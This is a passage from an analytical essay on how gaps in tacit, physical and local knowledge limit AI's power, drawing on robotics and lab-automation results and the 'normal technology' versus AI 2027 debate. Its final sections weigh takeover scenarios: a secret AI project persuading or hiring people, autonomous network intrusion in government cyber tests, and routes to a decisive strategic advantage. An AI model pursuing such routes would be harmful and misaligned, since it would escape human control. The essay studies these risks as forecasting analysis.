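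In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model that it had first trained on more than a million hours of video filmed from the point of view of people doing things, which the company equates to about 170 years of waking experience. The company says it has found the first true scaling law in robotics, meaning that results improve predictably as the data grow. This claim comes from a press release and needs outside tests on real jobs.

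Such pretraining can teach a model that people hold a jar still while they turn the lid, but the model needs another source to learn how much the lid will resist. *FM-VLA* (2026) therefore adds a force-based memory for tasks in which a robot must keep pressing on objects or sliding against them.

### Practice in simulation and on real robots

A simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without being damaged by falls. Goldberg says simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny changes in shape and on friction from microscopic bumps, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

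Developers can vary the friction, weight and lighting at random so that a model doesn't depend on one inaccurate version of the world. They can also limit what the simulator has to teach. *VLaRL* (2026) leaves a trained VLA unchanged and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train a smaller network that adjusts its commands:

final command = VLA's command + learned correction.

The researchers then tested real robots 40 times on each task, with two VLAs. The corrections raised the success rate in all eight combinations of task and VLA. If the corrections made no difference, all eight rates would rise by chance about once in 256 times. Simulation can therefore teach a model something useful about handling objects, at least when the model has already learned the basic movements elsewhere.

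A robot can also practise on the real task, where friction doesn't have to be simulated. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that reinforcement learning on real tasks made its robots more successful and faster. But real practice is slow, and a person or machine has to put the objects back after each attempt. At one minute per attempt, a single robot would need 190 years to make 100 million attempts, the number of proofs AlphaProof generated on computers. A thousand robots could do it in about 70 days.

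### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest set of teleoperation recordings he knew of was about one year long. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

This table compares several stores of data by how long they would take to play without a break.

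| Data | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | 100,000 years |
| All the video on YouTube (Goldberg) | 35,000 years |
| Video of human activity (Dyna Robotics) | 114 years |
| Package sorting by one company's robots (Goldberg) | 22 years |
| Recorded movements (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*) | 11 years |
| Largest teleoperation set in August 2025 (Goldberg) | 1 year |

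The Xiaomi figure comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, or recorded movements. If its recordings are comparable to those Goldberg counted, the largest set grew about elevenfold in less than a year. Growth at that rate would close the gap in about four years. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and collecting real recordings that fast would take a great many robots or people. But these figures show that the 100,000-year forecast depends on a collection rate that was out of date a year later.

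Robots may also need less data than chatbots did, because a VLA starts with much of what its underlying model learned from text and images. A hundred thousand hours is roughly the waking life of a 17-year-old, who can usually cook, carry shopping and tie a knot. This comparison suggests that the number of hours is only part of the problem. It doesn't show that Xiaomi's robot should match a teenager, because teenagers have touch, inherited reflexes and the freedom to choose what to practise.

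Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with others about when. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect training like a chatbot's to give humanoid robots skills such as surgery within a few years. Goldberg proposes combining learned models with older engineering methods, which calculate movements from geometry and physics, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which works this way, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Ambi's robots have sorted over 100 million packages, though they still drop one a few times an hour and people have to help. The robots' 22 years of recordings are much less varied than the internet.

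### Robot results from 2026

A robot's success rate depends on the objects, lighting, camera and scoring rules as well as on the model, a point *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) makes in its title. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) adds that high scores on familiar tasks are not enough to show that a robot can cope with new ones.

The table includes two tests on real robots from *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which compares a VLA given extra pretraining with one without it. It also includes a factory pilot of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, described in 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

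| Task | Success rate | Rate for comparison | Trials | Was it new to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks (*VLaRL*) | 57.5% | 40.0% without corrections | 40 | New shapes |
| Stacking cups (*VLaRL*) | 62.5% | 55.0% without corrections | 40 | New colours |
| Short one-armed tasks (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | 92.5% | 77.5% without extra pretraining | 10 per task | No |
| Longer tasks, with marks for each step (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | 82.5% | 47.5% without extra pretraining | 10 per task | New objects |
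| Sorting car parts (凤凰网) | 96% | None given | Undisclosed | Not stated |

The academic tests are small. A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and neither of *VLaRL*'s gains on new objects is large enough by itself to rule out chance. But the papers report how often the robots failed and compare similar systems under similar conditions. The hardest version of the longer tasks replaced every object with a kind the robot had not seen in training, such as a toy chicken or a pepper. The result is good evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar things, though putting new objects on the same table is a much smaller change than moving the robot to a new kitchen.

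Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, beating the previous best by 10.8 percentage points. The improvement was largest on combinations of tasks that were not in its training. Simulated kitchens are useful for comparing models across many tasks, but they may simulate friction inaccurately.

In the Gemini pilot, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of loose bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. A working factory is more demanding than a laboratory, but Google did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. If the 96% success rate meant 24 successes out of 25, the true rate could be as low as 80%. If the rate is per bracket, a robot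 that moves 500 brackets in a shift would make about 20 mistakes that someone would have to find.

Google also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains on Google's own tests, but a robot that fails nearly half the time is not ready to sweep unsupervised.

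Robots still struggle with tasks that require several fingers. Google's July model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions with a simple two-fingered gripper, according to company figures relayed in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. With a five-fingered hand, it sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time. Its success rate was 36% on a task that involved screwing something in, because it had to keep the parts aligned while twisting. These tasks differ, so the figures don't compare the two kinds of hand directly, but Google called work with several fingers "challenging".

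Companies have also put robots to work for customers. Figure has placed a humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina. One Physical Intelligence customer, which uses robots to pack orders, says each new model has been faster and more reliable, though it still employs a team to step in remotely when a robot gets stuck. These deployments show that businesses find the robots worth trying, but without counts of attempts and interventions, we can't tell how close the robots are to working alone.

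### Laboratories that need less hand skill

Automated laboratories avoid some of these difficulties by changing the work to suit the machine, as the bread-machine engineers did. A liquid-handling machine moves set volumes between plastic plates whose wells are always in the same positions, so it doesn't need a delicate touch or the ability to recognise an unfamiliar container. But somebody has to write every step as code, including steps that a technician would take without thinking.

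OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used an autonomous laboratory to let GPT-5 design mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. A unit conversion error once produced a plate that contained only two sugars and made no protein, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. A technician mixing the plate by hand might have noticed that most of the ingredients were missing. All the improvements concerned one protein, and when the researchers tried 12 others, a common test detected only six of them. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the protocols.

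In an earlier OpenAI study, *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. Over five rounds, it proposed 44 versions of the joining reaction. Scientists at the startup Red Queen Bio ran each batch, and the best results went into GPT-5's next prompt. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways to get the DNA into the bacteria in a single round.

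The best joining reaction raised the number of successful clones 2.6-fold, and the best way of getting DNA into bacteria raised it 36-fold. Together they produced 79 times as many clones from the same amount of DNA. The scientists measured each version only once in the first screening, and many of the top eight joining reactions did less well when retested. The final combination held up in repeated experiments, although OpenAI says the gains are specific to this set-up.

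Most of the improvement came from GPT-5's suggestion to concentrate the bacteria before adding the DNA, by spinning them in a centrifuge and removing half the liquid. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. Others had published a similar idea, though they concentrated the cells at an earlier stage. Laboratory custom can evidently be too cautious, and running many cheap experiments proposed by a model can reveal where.

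People did all the physical work in the main study. They mixed and heated the samples, put the DNA into the bacteria and counted the colonies that grew. They also chose the problem and the measure of success, postponed reactions for which they lacked reagents, and uploaded the results. They were trained scientists, unlike the beginners in the Boston trial, most of whom failed to assemble DNA. The study therefore strongly supports the claim that a model can improve a procedure when skilled people carry it out, but it provides no evidence that a model can do the physical work itself.

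In a separate test, a robot did some of the handling. It followed a procedure written in plain English, used cameras to find the equipment, and put DNA into bacteria by both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improved version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot carried them out, and 2.39 times as well when people did. But with either procedure, the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that the causes may include imprecise handling of liquids, poor temperature control and subtleties in how people treat the cells. So a robot may be skilled enough to show which of two procedures is better, but not to get the best results from either.

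### Copying a skill to another robot

A developer can copy a robot's weights to a thousand others of the same design as quickly as sending a file, whereas each new baker has to serve an apprenticeship. The robots can also share data from their practice, so one robot's trouble with a torn package helps train the rest. Sharing skills this way is the greatest advantage machines have in physical work, and it can make a skill worth teaching even if the first robot needs years of recordings to learn it.

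Differences in hardware reduce the advantage. If a shoulder joint turns by 30 degrees, the tip of a straight 50-centimetre arm travels about 26 centimetres, and the tip of an 80-centimetre arm travels about 42. A command that brings one robot's gripper to a cup may therefore make another's hit it. Cameras in different places also produce different images, and a policy that relies on a force sensor can't run unchanged on a robot without one.

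Developers deal with this by training one model on many kinds of robot, so it can learn what their movements have in common. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had taught only to one two-armed robot also worked on a humanoid and on a different pair of arms. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says a smaller version of the July model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial arm, though it had no recordings of that arm doing laundry. Its developers say it did about as well as people with hundreds of hours of teleoperation experience, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*.

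These are companies' accounts of their own systems, and all of them concern robots that handle objects with arms. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to whether such models transfer to robots that drive around. Even robots of the same design differ once in use, because a gripper wears smooth or someone knocks a camera, and each site has its own shelves and floors. Copying a model also copies its faults. If it mishandles a certain kind of bracket, every robot with the same weights is likely to do the same until the developer sends out a correction.

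## How far do these gaps limit the power that broad knowledge gives?

People who expect advanced AI to become very powerful seldom deny that it will lack some of this knowledge at first. They disagree with their critics about how long an AI system would take to acquire it and what its rivals could do in the meantime.

### Why some people expect a strong limit

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its largest effects to take decades. One of its reasons is that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations". Developers can't download such knowledge, so they have to release a product, see where it fails and improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to run separately in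 each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, partly because firms are reluctant to share data.

AI systems learn more slowly from practice where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last.

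Another of their examples is Epic Systems' tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected the judgement of doctors who had recognised the illness first.

Narayanan puts it more bluntly in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "Learning from the internet is over." He says AI must now learn by doing. Models have since learned a good deal that way, but much of that learning happened on developers' own computers, where one round of practice can take minutes. The argument is stronger for knowledge that can come only from customers, patients or factories.

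*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to the most powerful systems. For most tasks, Reed says, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work step by step. Programming is the exception, because the work itself is text. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that no public archive shows how startups negotiate a large round of funding. He also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at its developers' tests without getting better at such tasks.

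Reed probably overstates how much models need records of how work is done. Models have become much better at freelance design work, even though few designs on the internet come with a record of how people made them. But someone can judge a finished design within minutes, while nobody can rerun a negotiation to see whether another approach would have done better.

### Hanson's many small innovations

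The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 1998. He argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he thought progress must depend on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

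Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, a mailing-list reply, cited a finding about evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading advocate of the view that AI could improve itself explosively, pointed to research in which the sizes of helpful mutations followed an exponential distribution, with many small steps and a few large ones. In such a distribution, the largest fraction *q* of the steps contributes

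*q*(1 − ln *q*)

of the total. The largest tenth therefore contributes about 33%. If AI research followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, big insights would matter a great deal, but two thirds of the progress would still come from the other nine tenths.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a system good at many tasks needs thousands of good parts, and that one project can't improve them all much faster than everyone else combined. He compared this to industry, which needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging it.

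Innovations also tend to be narrow. In an interview summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson noted that Google's advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's view that in brains, cities and economies, architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". According to *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), a summary of a later article, Hanson thinks the feared intelligence explosion requires a new method of self-improvement that works across a very wide range of tasks.

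Language models are evidence against part of this. In 2014 Hanson thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Twelve years later, models trained by broadly the same methods can answer expert questions in law and virology and help prove famous theorems. Hanson could reply that the methods are general but the detail came from the millions of people who wrote the training corpus. If so, progress should be slower where people have written little down, which fits the evidence from robots and laboratories. He has also been right so far that no single project would leave all the others far behind.

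### Why others expect AI to get past the gaps

Bostrom's scenario depends on what he calls the crossover, the point after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than work by others does. He thought a system might then go from human-level ability to surpassing humanity's combined intellectual ability within days, months or a few years. The project that built the system could gain a decisive strategic advantage if the project was far enough ahead of its competitors. In this scenario, missing knowledge is one more problem for a very capable system to solve.

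The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took decades because software needed far more examples than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow feedback loops therefore assumes that AI will never learn from experience as efficiently as people, which the AI Futures Project sees no reason to believe.

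The paper also argues that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Hospitals may take years to approve an official system, but a doctor can type in a treatment plan today and ask what is wrong with it. The doctor then supplies the local knowledge that the model lacks. The users who matter most in the paper's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It acknowledges that factories present more barriers, but argues that AI could help people overcome them.

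Learning efficiency helps a lot when the missing knowledge is a skill, but less when it is a fact the system has never encountered. Even a gifted new employee has to find out which supplier is unreliable, though asking one colleague may be enough. Reed similarly objects that better learning can't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. But an AI system that can ask questions and run experiments can create some of that data.

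Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. Even with a better-designed model, people would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish. The words "and should be" matter because some of these limits are rules that people could relax. A five-year follow-up of patients has to take five years, but a government can let a factory open without a long review. The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to influence officials who make such decisions.

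In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides agree that when AI takes over part of a research process, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. They also agree that this would change with "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Such a system could move on to each new bottleneck as it appeared.

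They disagree about whether anyone could build it mostly inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long contact with the outside world, but admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Both sides also expected that AI still would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later had a mathematician's guidance, but it makes that forecast look too cautious for fields where a computer can check the result.

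### A slow part and a weak step

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 60 on reading, design and analysis and 40 on hands-on work. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes

60/100 + 40 = 40.6 weeks,

which is about 2.5 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster would save only half a week. Halving the hands-on work would save 20 weeks and make the whole project about 4.9 times faster than it was originally.

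Missing knowledge can also make a project fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps and all of them must succeed. Nine have a 95% chance of success, but the tenth depends on craft that the system lacks, so its chance is 10%. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

0.95⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.063,

or about 6%. Raising the nine good steps to 99% would bring that only to about 9%, while raising the weak one to 50% would bring it to about 32%.

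These calculations assume the steps are fixed, and the second also assumes they are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another. Real plans break both assumptions. A good planner may redesign the work to remove the weak step, but one mistaken belief about a material could spoil several steps at once.

Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If a step has a 10% chance of working, seven independent attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9⁷). But if every attempt fails because the same fact is missing, as when the TEA laser builders stood the capacitor on the bench, repeating the step in the same way does not help. The builder has to vary the attempts and be able to tell when one has worked.

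### Four ways round a missing piece

An AI system, or the people using it, can hire someone who has the missing knowledge, buy it, rediscover it by experiment, or find a method that doesn't need it. Cases in earlier sections partly illustrate the first three, and the shipping container is an example of the fourth.

| Way round | Example | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with someone who knows | Measuring the Q of sapphire in Glasgow | A few weeks of shared work | About a year from the first visit |
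| Buy it | Spirit Airlines' records | $10 million | About three months from auction to court approval |
| Rediscover it | Fogbank | $69 million for the final effort | Eight years from the decision to make more, including building a plant |
| Do without it | Shipping containers | New ships, cranes and ports | A decade before regular Atlantic services |

Hiring people is often the quickest way to fill these gaps because it brings in skills that nobody has to describe. A system without hands could pay a laboratory to run its experiments, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning procedure. But an expert can refuse, ask what the work is for, or report it. One person may also know only a small part of what a team does together.

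A secret project might have to persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do this much better than trained people. They note that in some tests the people being persuaded had nothing to lose, or at most a £20 bonus. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human persuader should be the limit. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal details about its opponents was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the online debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. The experiment tested opinions rather than actions, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Ordinary hiring needs less persuasion because the salary makes the work worth doing.

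Buying knowledge works best when it is in a document or built into a product, like the finished laser that one British laboratory bought. The buyer must know what to ask for, and the owner must be willing to sell. A company that depends on a secret process may refuse any reasonable price.

Rediscovering unwritten knowledge takes far fewer resources on a computer than in a factory. Reed cites a company whose engineers each spend about a week building a practice environment that corrects one observed failure in a leading model. He infers that progress will be slow and piecemeal, but at that rate 200 engineers could build about 10,000 environments a year. A large AI company could afford that, but would find it harder to recruit engineers who understand the work well enough to simulate it.

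A reader who replied to Hanson on Overcoming Bias used shipping containers to argue that reorganising what already exists can be faster than inventing something new. Dockers used to pack loose barrels, sacks and crates into a ship by hand, which took time and skill. Containers made much of that skill unnecessary. According to Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006), loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton in 1956, while loading the first American container ship that year cost less than 16 cents a ton. But using containers widely took years of physical work and bargaining. Ports had to buy cranes and negotiate with the dockers' unions, and regular container services across the Atlantic began only in 1966.

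### From software to war

Cybersecurity is one of the fields where the gaps matter least. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimated would take people 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a success rate of about 96% per step would produce that result (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). At 99% per step, the model would complete the attack 72% of the time. So when no step depends on craft knowledge the model lacks, a small improvement in general reliability can greatly increase its chance of completing the whole task.

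By December, the leading models had passed a harder test. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no planted way in, whose design had undergone a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest attempt took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50. No security team was watching, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience.

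The model could find out how this particular network was set up by examining the computers, though no textbook could have contained that information. Local knowledge is much easier to get when it is stored on the system an AI is working on. Real defenders would make it harder to get, because they can change the system during an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is also weaker here. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought the risks of AI were abnormal (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). In their reply to him, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether society can strengthen its defences.

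Manufacturing is closer to the 40-week example. AI can design a part in minutes, but someone has to make it, measure it and adjust the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor write that factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners learned by experiment how to reorganise buildings, jobs and training around production lines. AI might suggest a good layout sooner, but someone still has to build the line before AI can run it.

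In biology, cells take days to grow and patients may take years to show whether a treatment works. AI can save a great deal of time by choosing better experiments, which can reduce the share of hands-on work. The trials with novices suggest that models in 2025 gave beginners only modest help in the lab. A company with experienced staff and robots already has much of the practical ability those beginners lacked, so it could gain much more from the same model.

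Politics depends heavily on facts people keep to themselves, such as what a legislator would accept in return for a vote. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast politics, and that trained teams are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replies that experts in 1980 might have said the same, before researchers identified superforecasters and learned to combine their predictions. It also notes that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. A company allowed to learn from those conversations might discover a lot about what people want, but it would learn less about a private deal that nobody had typed into a chatbot.

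War combines all these difficulties with an enemy who hides facts and changes tactics. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. The AI Futures Project counts armed forces among the most important users, and cites $800 million in American defence contracts with four AI companies. An army that already collects battlefield data can give a model information that public text lacks. But it still has to build drones, train crews and keep them supplied, so a lead in software may take months to affect the fighting.

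An AI system would probably need to succeed in several of these fields to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Cyberattacks might help it with the others, for example by exposing a company's private designs. However, a stolen design would still leave the slow work of building from it, as Soviet engineers found with the atomic bomb.

### When rivals lack the same knowledge

Advantage is relative, so a gap that all competitors share can change how far ahead the leader is, but not who leads. This table applies the 100-week example to four competitors.

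| Competitor | Reading, design and analysis | Hands-on work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks |
| AI that is 10 times faster | 6 weeks | 40 weeks | 46 weeks |
| AI that is 100 times faster | 0.6 weeks | 40 weeks | 40.6 weeks |
| AI that is 10 times faster, and a better workshop | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |

The third competitor's AI is ten times as fast as the second's, but the third competitor finishes only about five weeks earlier. If the project had been all reading and analysis, the third competitor would have finished in a tenth of the time. The shared gap therefore reduces the value of better AI, though five weeks could be enough to win a winner-takes-all race, such as a race to file a patent.

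Despite its weaker model, the fourth competitor beats the third because it has better machines or more experienced staff. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on adoption to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), in which Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economic power depends more on how widely it uses a new technology than on whether it invented it. Reed likewise thinks that owners of industrial and military data have more bargaining power than they realise, and gives Ukraine as an example of a country using that power.

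Human rivals have gaps too. An engineer at a car company knows only a fraction of what its staff collectively know, and each company lacks most of what its competitors know. An AI system with broad knowledge may avoid some of the meetings and misunderstandings that slow such organisations down. This advantage is greatest against a single rival whose specialists work badly together.

Bostrom's definition is much harder to meet, because a decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over the whole world. The rest of the world has nearly all the factories, experienced workers and private records, and, as Hayek argued, people can trade what they have without bringing it together in one place. Hanson's objection is strongest here, since improvements in AI that help one project usually help its competitors too. A project could avoid this by keeping its improvements secret, but Hanson notes that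 it would then lose the income from selling them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the leading models within months, because the core techniques are well known. Much of the text that gives a model its breadth is also public. A competitor can therefore copy breadth more easily than it can copy an experienced factory team. A lead in breadth may be short unless its owner quickly uses it to gain something harder to copy.
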